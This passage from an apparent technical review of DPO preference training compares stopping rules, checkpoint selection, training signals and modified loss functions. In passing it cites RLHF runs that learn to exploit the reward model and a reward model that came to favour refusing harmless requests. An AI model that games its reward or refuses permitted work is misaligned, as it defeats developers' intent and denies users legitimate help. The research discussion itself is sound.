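However, the banking collapse from 0.058 before DPO to 0.01 is equivalent to a drop from just under six successes to one, out of 97 tasks. Tang gives no error bars and tested only one model. Tang also used the same tasks to supply the training pairs, choose the best configuration and report its final score, which was 0.355 compared with 0.338 without DPO. Picking the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to exaggerate the gain. A chosen reward of +0.03 is also so close to zero that repeating the run might well make it negative.

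The rule of stopping as soon as the chosen reward turns negative probably suits tool calls better than conversation. A customer-service task has few correct next actions, so making a correct one less probable is likely to do harm. In the open-ended tasks discussed earlier, DPO made chosen answers much less likely and still raised win rates, so following the rule would have meant missing a good model.

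*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) used nearly the opposite rule and kept the checkpoint with the largest reward margin. The model generated new answers for its preference pairs during training, and the rewards of both chosen and rejected answers rose. The aim was to stop before the model began repeating near-identical high-reward sentences. On a fixed set of training pairs, the loss keeps pushing margins up, so the last checkpoint will often have the largest margin.

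### Why held-out loss is a poor stopping rule

Loss on held-out pairs reveals memorisation that the training loss can't show. But the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss often doesn't write the best answers.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. After each epoch, an AI judge compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of its starting model. Under DPO, win rates for all four models rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was worse than the one with the highest win rate.

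Timings reported by Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor win rate during training, although the paper concludes that they can't and that early stopping is therefore not an option. Generating and judging the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.61 hours to train it for an epoch, so a check after every epoch would add about 14% to the training time. One check per epoch may be too few, however, because Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates peak a quarter of the way through the first epoch.

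A lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, even when the pairs are recent and representative. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a constructed example in which the loss is measured on answers sampled during training. One model has a loss of 0.51 and beats the initial model 54% of the time. Another has a loss of 0.78, worse than the 0.693 at which DPO starts, but wins 67% of the time. This happens because gaps in the initial model's log-probabilities affect the loss differently from the win rate.

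In supervised fine-tuning too, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss may not perform best on the target tasks. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared supervised runs on three versions of a dataset. Held-out loss was lowest near step 600 in all three, but two of the models did best on agent tasks at step 1,396. In the paper's DPO runs, checkpoints were saved every 50 steps and selected by accuracy on development tasks.

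*EvalStop* (2026) measured how often different stopping rules make mistakes in RLHF, where some runs learn to exploit the reward model. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of these runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on evaluation results stopped just 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were bad. The rates may be quite different for DPO, which uses a different form of loss, but they show that a loss curve can be a poor guide to whether a run has gone wrong.

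### Entropy and probability mass over the top ten tokens

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for warning signs in a model's next-token probabilities. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss from SLiC. For each method they tried six settings of its main hyperparameter. Every run lasted at most one epoch, or about 1,950 updates on UltraFeedback's 62,600 pairs.

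Shi and colleagues used a reward model to score each answer to 433 prompts against an answer from another model, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. They converted the score difference into a win probability with the sigmoid function, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. Runs with larger gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers did not reliably do better. In the 7B model's DPO and IPO runs, win probability tended to fall when the gap was very large, especially after about 1,000 updates, or halfway through the data. The best results usually came when the likelihoods of both answers were in the middle of the observed range.

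The first warning sign is falling entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. If their probabilities are p₁ to p₁₀, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₁₀ log₂ p₁₀)

The entropy of the ten most likely tokens is high when they are about equally likely and low when one dominates. The second sign of overtraining is a fall in their total probability, p₁ + … + p₁₀, known as the probability mass. Averaging each quantity over many positions and prompts gives one number per checkpoint.

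The made-up example below uses three tokens instead of ten. The entropy column shows the entropy of the three probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1.

| Stage | Probabilities of the top three tokens | Mass | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60%, 25%, 10% | 95% | 1.27 |
| Early in training | 45%, 30%, 20% | 95% | 1.51 |
| Later, one token dominates | 90%, 4%, 1% | 95% | 0.34 |
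| Later, probability spreads out | 30%, 25%, 20% | 75% | 1.57 |

Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose. Shi and colleagues explain that the tokens of the chosen answers started out more likely than the alternatives, so when they lost probability, the alternatives caught up. The model's answers became more varied, and its win probability improved. Later, other tokens overtook the chosen ones and began to dominate, and entropy fell, which looks much like the squeezing effect. Win probability often peaked just as entropy began to fall.

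The wording of answers kept growing more varied across prompts even after entropy began to fall, so a developer who checked only for varied wording would have seen no problem.

Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. This made the model more likely to pick a token outside the top ten, which can make answers more random or cause them to switch language partway through.

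Falling entropy is better supported than falling mass as a sign of overtraining. In the 35B model's DPO and IPO runs on a second dataset, entropy clearly dropped after 500 updates in one setting of each method, and win probability declined too. Mass did not fall in any of those runs, or in the 7B model's runs on the same data. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping a run when entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't establish a threshold that works across models. In some of the 7B runs, entropy recovered and win probability improved with it, so stopping at the first dip could be too early.

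No later study seems to test either sign directly on DPO. The nearest evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse on test tasks, and checkpoints that had kept more entropy up to that point tended to be more accurate. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025), rewarding entropy directly did not reliably prevent over-optimisation and was associated with its onset, so high entropy doesn't rule out overtraining.

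A more direct test for narrowing is to sample several answers to each prompt and score the best one. Suppose one checkpoint solves the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, while another solves each task half the time. The first looks better with one attempt per task, but with four attempts the second solves about 94%. *Thomson* (2026) used this kind of test to choose a DPO model for further reinforcement learning, where the model needs a range of good answers to learn from. On prompts kept out of both DPO stages, its final DPO checkpoint beat the starting model at every number of samples tested.

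### How checkpoint selection can hide the damage

Developers usually save several checkpoints and keep the one that scores best on a development set. If that set covers only one behaviour, they can end up keeping the most overtrained checkpoint. The made-up scores below are for a model trained only to resist persuasion.

| Checkpoint | Resists false claims | Accepts true corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
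| 1 | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 58% | 45% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Checkpoint 3 is the best checkpoint on a development set that contains only false claims, but checkpoint 1 is the best on a balanced set. Checkpoint 3 scores 10 points higher than checkpoint 1 on resistance and 42 points lower on openness to correction. The one-sided set misses this drop because it has no examples that test openness to correction.

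Stengel-Eskin and colleagues selected their one-sided models in this way, but used both kinds of example to select the balanced models. They tested every model on a balanced set, which is why the damage appears in their results. However, the one-sided and balanced models differed in how they were selected as well as how they were trained, and some of the one-sided models may have had better checkpoints that were not kept.

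Measuring only the change in accuracy can also hide damage. The resist-only 70B model did very badly on the trivia questions, but when each answer was challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell by only 0.40 points, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The small drop was no improvement, because so many of the answers the resist-only model kept were wrong. The balanced model, which started about as accurate as the untrained one, gained 0.23 points.

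### A practical procedure

The first step is to list the behaviours that oppose the one being trained, then build a held-out set for each side before training starts. The two sets should be about the same size whatever the training mix, and neither should contain reworded training prompts, because a model can memorise details of those. Each set is best split in two, with one half for choosing a checkpoint and the other for a single final test. Otherwise, any luck that helped a checkpoint get chosen will also inflate its final score.

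At each checkpoint, the developer measures ranking accuracy separately for each set, adjusting for answer length in the same way every time. Reward accuracy is also useful because it shows whether pairs have moved in the right direction, even if their order hasn't changed. Checkpoints should be closest together early in the run.

The developer also needs to read or judge the model's own answers, again for both sides. A model can have a high win rate and still lose general ability. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO on answers sampled during training, some models trained for harmlessness won more than 90% of comparisons under a weak judge while their accuracy on ability benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The final judge should therefore be different from whatever labelled the training pairs, and the developer should also run a short test of general ability.

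To estimate KL divergence, the developer needs to sample fresh answers from the current model, without restricting it to its most likely tokens, instead of using the stored answers. This check can distinguish runs that look the same in the log, such as Kruzhilov's two runs with nearly equal validation losses.

Finally, the whole run needs repeating with different random seeds. In the same study of online DPO, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.90, so a single run could have shown little harm or a very large drop. Three seeds are enough to reveal instability of that size, but not to measure it precisely.

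| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected rewards in the log | Likelihood displacement | Whether the displacement does harm; opposed pairs missing from the data |
| Ranking accuracy for each group | Reversed order on opposed pairs | Poor generated answers; any behaviour without its own group |
| Judged answers at several checkpoints | A decline in what users would see | Faults the judge overlooks; rare prompts, unless scored separately |
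| Tests of general ability | Lost knowledge and refusals to answer | Changes in tone or in when the model gives way |
| KL divergence | Large movement behind an ordinary-looking loss | Whether the movement helped |
| Entropy and mass of the top ten tokens | Probability concentrating or spreading out | A model that is confidently wrong on one side |
| Several samples per prompt | A narrower range of good answers | Behaviours that the prompts don't test |
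| Repeated seeds | Unstable training and lucky checkpoints | Faults that every run shares, such as one-sided data |

The order in which the scores change helps identify the cause. If the opposed group gets worse from the first checkpoint and never recovers, the likely cause is one-sided data, and stopping earlier will limit the harm but not prevent it. If the group improves and then declines, the run has probably gone on too long. In a mixed dataset, an early fall may be the temporary dip described earlier, so it makes sense to train for a few more checkpoints before giving up on the run. If chosen answers still rank above rejected ones in both groups but the generated answers get worse, the developer should check the chosen rewards and entropy next.

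## What reduces the damage, and what each remedy costs

Different failures need different remedies, but most proposed remedies change the loss function. Researchers have tested nearly all of these only on general benchmarks.

### Limiting how far gaps widen

IPO's fixed target stops gaps from widening without limit, but it can also stop training too soon. At β = 0.1, if the rejected response starts with a log-probability 10 nats higher than the preferred one's, it is still 5 nats higher when the pair reaches the target.

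*SLIME* (2026) bases its limit on the model's current gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It multiplies max(0, m − gap) by a sigmoid that controls how the push fades, so a pair adds nothing to the loss once its gap reaches m. A pair that starts with a smaller gap has further to go before it reaches that limit. The drawback is three extra settings: two margins and the steepness of the sigmoid.

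AMaPO, the adaptive method from Deng and colleagues, sets a different target for each pair. It starts from SimPO's score, which is β times the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected answers. Call this the pair's lead, r. Let μ be the average lead in the current batch and s its standard deviation. Then

γ = max(0, μ · (μ − r)/s)

target h = β · e^γ if γ is above zero, and 0 otherwise

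loss = −log σ(r − h)

AMaPO treats h as a fixed number during each update, so the model can't lower its loss by shrinking the target. The table shows AMaPO's results for four made-up pairs with β = 3, μ = 0.5 and s = 1, alongside SimPO's results with a fixed target of 1.

| Lead r | AMaPO's target | AMaPO's gradient weight | SimPO's gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
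| 0.4 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| −0.5 | 4.95 | 0.996 | 0.82 |

AMaPO's formula uses the batch average as the cutoff for a zero target, although Deng and colleagues describe that target as applying to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The second and third pairs are both in the right order and almost identical, yet one gets nearly three times the weight of the other. Some pairs will always fall below the average, however long training lasts, so AMaPO redirects training effort but doesn't end it. If the average lead is negative, the printed formula works backwards, giving a target to pairs above the average and none to those below it.

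The results are still good. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, with the length-corrected rate before the raw one. α-DPO is another method that sets a separate target for each pair.

| Method | Llama3-8B-Base | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Base | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 / 15.5 | 40.3 / 37.9 | 15.1 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 / 14.2 | 35.6 / 35.6 | 11.8 / 9.4 | 20.3 / 20.3 |
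| SimPO | 22.0 / 20.3 | 44.7 / 40.5 | 21.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 34.8 |
| α-DPO | 21.7 / 20.6 | 46.6 / 39.6 | 17.2 / 13.0 | 34.2 / 33.8 |
| AMaPO | 26.4 / 21.4 | 46.1 / 41.3 | 24.3 / 20.6 | 34.5 / 35.1 |

AMaPO beats DPO everywhere, but much of that lead comes from the SimPO score it builds on. Its raw win rate is within about a point of SimPO's in every column, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points. Its length-corrected gains over SimPO on the two Base models are clearer. IPO scores below DPO throughout, so a finite target doesn't guarantee a better model.

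The ablations, which remove parts of the method, are less favourable. Each cell again gives the length-corrected win rate and then the raw one.

| Version of AMaPO | Llama3-8B-Base | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.4 / 21.4 | 46.1 / 41.3 |
| No scaling by the batch's spread | 24.8 / 20.4 | 44.2 / 39.6 |
| No exponential | 24.0 / 17.6 | 47.1 / 42.9 |
| Neither | 20.7 / 16.4 | 47.2 / 42.5 |
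| No zero target | 22.3 / 21.1 | 48.6 / 45.0 |

Every part of the method helps on the Base model. On the Instruct model, three of the four reduced versions beat the full method on both measures, and the best of them omits the rule meant to prevent overfitting. Deng and colleagues defend the full design with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, where it gets 7.2 and the reduced versions get 7.0 or less. This is weak evidence for the full design, given that its raw win rate is 3.7 points lower.

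Batch size also matters, because it changes the estimate of the average lead. Increasing the batch from 16 to 64 pairs raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 24.5% to 25.8% but cut the length-corrected win rate from 27.9% to 22.1%, about the same as SimPO's. Deng and colleagues suggest that pushing too hard on difficult pairs makes the model's output distribution too sharp. AMaPO also did worse than SimPO on competition mathematics in all four settings, most clearly on Mistral-7B-Base (1.30% against 2.49%).

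### Which pairs deserve more weight

AMaPO gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, give these pairs less weight and also report gains. Their loss is −p^γ log p, where p = σ(margin) is the probability that DPO assigns to the label and γ = 0.05. The extra factor p^γ shrinks the loss on pairs where p is low.

| Margin | DPO's gradient weight | FocalPO's gradient weight |
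|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.303 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.580 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.708 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 |

FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. It barely changes the weight of pairs with positive margins and reduces the weight of pairs with very negative margins. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-corrected win rate was 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. On a Mistral-7B base model, the rates were 22.5% for FocalPO, 20.6% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO.

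The Mistral gain is hard to attribute to FocalPO's new weights, because they treat narrowed and widened pairs almost alike in those runs. With β = 0.01, a pair whose gap has narrowed by 50 nats has a margin of only −0.5. FocalPO multiplies DPO's weight by 0.91 for that pair and by 0.95 for a pair whose gap has widened by 50 nats. With 805 test prompts, noise could easily hide the effect of such a small difference.

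Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis, multiplying the loss by (1 − p) to favour pairs the model ranks wrongly, and found that it did worse than DPO. But this version changes DPO's weights much more than FocalPO does. At a margin of 2, it cuts the weight by about three-quarters, whereas FocalPO changes it by at most about a fifth between margins of −2 and 2. The test shows that a strong emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs can hurt performance, but not whether a mild one would.

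AMaPO and FocalPO conflict less than their descriptions suggest, because they define a correctly ranked pair differently. AMaPO uses the model's current preference, and FocalPO uses the change in preference since the reference model. If the reference model ranked two equally long answers in the wrong order by 40 nats and training has reduced the gap to 10, the 30-nat improvement gives a margin of 3 at β = 0.1. FocalPO therefore treats the pair as correct, while AMaPO treats it as wrong. The two methods conflict only on pairs that are in the wrong order and that training has pushed further in the wrong direction.

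No published test compares the two methods directly. Deng and colleagues discuss FocalPO but don't include it in their results. The two Llama-3-Instruct experiments also used different reward models to label their pairs, and DPO itself scored 40.3% in one and 48.2% in the other, a bigger difference than either new method made.

Whether to train harder on a pair the model has not learned depends on why the model has not learned it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by training models on half of a dataset and measuring the loss on the other half. They repeated the split three times and ranked every pair by its average held-out loss. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on only the easiest pairs, from easy to hard.

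Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.1% under DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off using the same AlpacaEval prompts, which biases these figures upward. Scores on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark, also improved, from 10.4% to 17.0% for Mistral-7B and from 15.9% to 24.1% for Llama-3-8B.

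Limited model capacity seems to be a bigger reason than wrong labels that hard pairs lower performance. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller, cleaner dataset, performance still dropped, and changing the learning rate didn't help.

Label noise still plays a part, since hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. Its method gives less weight to a comparison that the model contradicts, and flips the label if the contradiction is strong enough. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins would drop sharply after a small,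 deliberately harmful change to the model's parameters. In its noisy datasets, these tend to be the mislabelled pairs.

Some evidence instead favours training on difficult pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the 10–15% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, on the grounds that the model learns most from the most challenging examples, and reports better results than other selection methods. This may be consistent with Selective DPO if small gaps mostly identify pairs on which the model has no clear preference, rather than pairs where it strongly prefers the wrong response.

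All of these methods could harm opposed pairs without their benchmarks showing it. In the earlier example with 90% type A pairs and 10% type B, training on the mix at first moves B the wrong way. At B's lowest point, an A pair has a loss of about 0.13 and a B pair about 1.11. A filter that removes the highest-loss pairs at that point would delete every B pair. FocalPO would slow the B pairs' recovery, and a method that reverses contradicted labels might train the model to do the opposite of what the developer wanted. AMaPO would push the B pairs harder, which is right in this example but would be wrong if they were labelling mistakes.

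Selective DPO also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training six extra models, each on half the data, before the main run. It tends to produce longer answers too. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one takes less compute but worked slightly less well.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Several remedies act on the two answers in a pair separately. Let a be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and b the corresponding change for the rejected answer, so that Δ = a − b.

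The most direct fix adds an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a constant α. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows why α is hard to set. The total push on the chosen answer is β times the pair's gradient weight, plus α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term dominates, because it always contributes 1 while DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and 0.0007 once the margin reaches 5. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss pushed the chosen answers towards 100% probability and moved the model far from its reference.

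DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of λβ · max(0, −a) from DPO's margin, where a is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. The penalty therefore applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 5, and the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer by 30. Under DPO, the margin is 2 and the gradient weight is 0.12. Under DPO-Positive, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.95, and the chosen answer is pushed up six times as strongly as the rejected one is pushed down. Once the chosen answer is back at its reference level, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's. The rejected answer's log-probability can still fall without limit, and in a toy test by Cho and colleagues, some probability still shifted to answers that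 were neither chosen nor rejected.

Bounded-DPO limits how much the gap between the chosen and rejected answers can grow by making the rejected answer less likely. In the loss, it replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities. With an equal mixture, the rejected answer can contribute at most 0.69 nats to the gap. A margin of 2 at β = 0.1 requires a gap of 20 nats, so at least 19.3 must come from making the chosen answer more likely.

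Cho and colleagues compared the methods on the instruction-following test IFEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores are percentages.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

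Each figure comes from one run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. The supervised term may hurt performance in conversation. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Nguyen and colleagues measured a win rate of 66.5% with the term and 71.1% with plain DPO.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a number f below 1, so the margin becomes β(a − f·b). In the example from the discussion of coupled gradients, the chosen answer's squared gradient was 4, the rejected answer's was 9, and their dot product was 5. The table shows the changes in that example after one small first step, in the same units as before.

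| f | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Reducing f raises the chosen answer's probability but slows the growth of the gap between the two answers, and at 0.5 the rejected answer also becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a single step whenever the overlap between the two answers' gradients is positive but smaller than the squared norm of the rejected answer's gradient. On UltraFeedback, with Llama 3 8B before preference training, the overlap was positive in 71.4% of pairs, and a lower f would slow the gap's growth in 81.7%.

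Full training runs showed the same trade-off. As f rose from 0.5 to 0.95, reward accuracy rose and the chosen answers became less likely. At f = 0.99, the chosen answers were still visibly more likely than under DPO, with almost no loss of reward accuracy. Lowering f gradually from 1 to 0.75 during training gave a better balance than fixing it at 0.75.

Making the chosen answers more likely didn't reliably improve the answers the models generated. At f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so the average token was about four times as likely. On MT-Bench, the same setting scored 6.44 for Llama 3 8B, against DPO's 6.51, and tied with DPO at 6.88 for Qwen 2 7B. Llama did best at f = 0.9, with 6.74. None of the ten fixed settings beat DPO on Qwen, though some gradual schedules did. Yang and colleagues report higher win rates, but their judge compared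 answers with the dataset's reference answer and gave credit for similarity, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

Training can fail when f is above 1. At f = 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text, probably because the model can then lower its loss just by making both answers less likely. With f below 1, the same change raises the loss.

The gates and displacement-resistant losses described earlier also make the chosen answer more probable but leave a smaller gap.

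### Limiting drift from the reference model

Generating new pairs throughout training would keep the data close to what the model currently writes, but it is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues instead reweight the old pairs, a technique called importance sampling. They multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

In the notation above, the weight w = e^(a + b) starts at 1 for every pair. If the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 1 nat and the rejected answer's by 4, w is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the pair has almost no further influence. Most weights shrink during training, so the run slows to a halt without a preset stopping point. In theory, the weighted loss matches the average loss on freshly generated pairs if the reference model could have produced every answer the trained model now writes.

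A few pairs can instead get very large weights. If both answers in a pair have gained 5 nats, w is about 22,000, and that pair would dominate the batch. Nguyen and colleagues therefore clip the weights at a maximum, ε. (Their printed formula takes the larger of w and ε, which would set a minimum, but they describe a maximum in the text around it.) Their best setting was log ε = 1, which caps the weight at 2.7 and gave a win rate of about 92% on summaries. It also produced the highest KL divergence of the caps they tried. Lowering the cap reduces how much a few pairs can dominate, but it also makes updates smaller.

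This explains how the method can move further than its rivals at β = 0.1, as it did in the summarisation runs, but much less than they do at β = 0.01. With strong regularisation, the weights stay closer to 1, and some pairs get up to 2.7 times their normal influence. With weak regularisation, both answers in many pairs become much less likely, so those pairs stop influencing training.

On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 the gain was only half a point (6.33% against 5.81%), and another method, χ-PO, did better at 6.85%. The method adds little computation. Its main drawback is that a pair whose answers have both collapsed in probability gets almost no gradient, so the method can prevent further damage but not repair it. It also doesn't detect reversals. If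 the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's rises by 5, the changes cancel and w is still 1.

### Supplying the missing side

None of these losses can teach a model a behaviour that the pairs never reward. For one-sided data, the remedy is to add pairs that reward the opposite behaviour, and this has the best direct evidence on opposed pairs. Balanced training avoided the collapse in the two persuasion experiments and in the value-conflict experiments.

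Balancing requires more data. The balanced set that Tan and colleagues built was almost twice the size of the one-sided set. Balancing also weakened some of the intended behaviour, as the balanced model abandoned far more correct answers under pressure than the fully one-sided model did.

Pairing the two sides within each question makes the balance easier to control. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained models to disagree with users who hold wrong opinions, and turned each trivia question into two pairs covering both directions of opinion. This was meant to stop the models from learning to disagree with everyone, but the experiment had no unpaired version for comparison. It did include a control run with the same prompts and number of updates, but with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled at random. Adding such a run to a study of overtraining would help separate the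 effect of the preferences from the effect of updating the model at all.

More fundamentally, someone has to know which opposite behaviour to include. That is easy when the opposites are resisting and accepting persuasion, but much harder when the problem is a side effect. When Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's data to reduce its bias towards long answers, the model began to favour refusing harmless requests, because refusals are short. Someone building a dataset about length would have little reason to include harmless requests before seeing that failure.

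### Tests on opposed pairs

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested on opposed pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Lower win rates than DPO in published comparisons | No |
| AMaPO | Sensitive to batch size; weaker at mathematics than SimPO | Partly, on style |
| FocalPO | May neglect a minority behaviour | No |
| Selective DPO | Six extra training runs; may delete a minority behaviour | No |
| Supervised term | Can dominate training and increase drift | No |
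| DPO-Positive | Rejected answer can still collapse | No |
| DPO-Shift | Smaller gaps | No |
| Importance-sampled DPO | Gives up on pairs whose answers have both collapsed | No |
| Balanced or paired data | More data; someone must identify the other side | Yes, on persuasion and values |
| Early stopping | Slowly learned pairs remain unlearned | Only indirectly |

RM-Bench partly tests how AMaPO handles opposed pairs, because the benchmark's easy and hard comparisons are opposed in style. AMaPO scored 25.4% on the hard comparisons with both Base models, about 2 points above SimPO, but with Mistral-7B-Instruct it scored 15.9% to SimPO's 17.8%. Models trained with either method still rank the worse answer higher in most hard cases. Nguyen and colleagues trained on data that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, but they report a single win rate, so a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

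### Stopping early

Stopping early is the remedy that requires the fewest resources. It needs no new loss function or data, and it saves computing time. Choosing when to stop is difficult, though, because Barla and colleagues found held-out loss to be a poor guide.

The share of answers that stop mid-sentence is easy to measure and can help to decide when a full evaluation is worth running. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tracked this share in models trained on different budgets. At the largest budget, $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's win rate for helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794, while the share of cut-off answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The paper recommends the measure as a check and not as a stopping rule, because an unchanged share doesn't prove that further training is safe.

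We can fairly well predict which pairs early stopping will leave unlearned. Gao and colleagues recorded the step at which models learned each of 300 held-out pairs, counting a pair as learned once its margin stayed above 0.4. The steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the order in which models learned the pairs was very consistent across ten runs of each of four models. A run that stops at step 250 therefore tends to miss the same pairs whatever the random seed.

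Under-training the pairs a model learns slowly may not hurt its general chat quality, since Selective DPO improved models by deliberately leaving out hard pairs. It is a problem if the slow pairs teach the rarer of two opposed behaviours. The closest test is the one-sided experiment by Tan and colleagues. Training on less of the data reduced the damage there, but it couldn't teach the model to accept corrections, which no pair rewarded.
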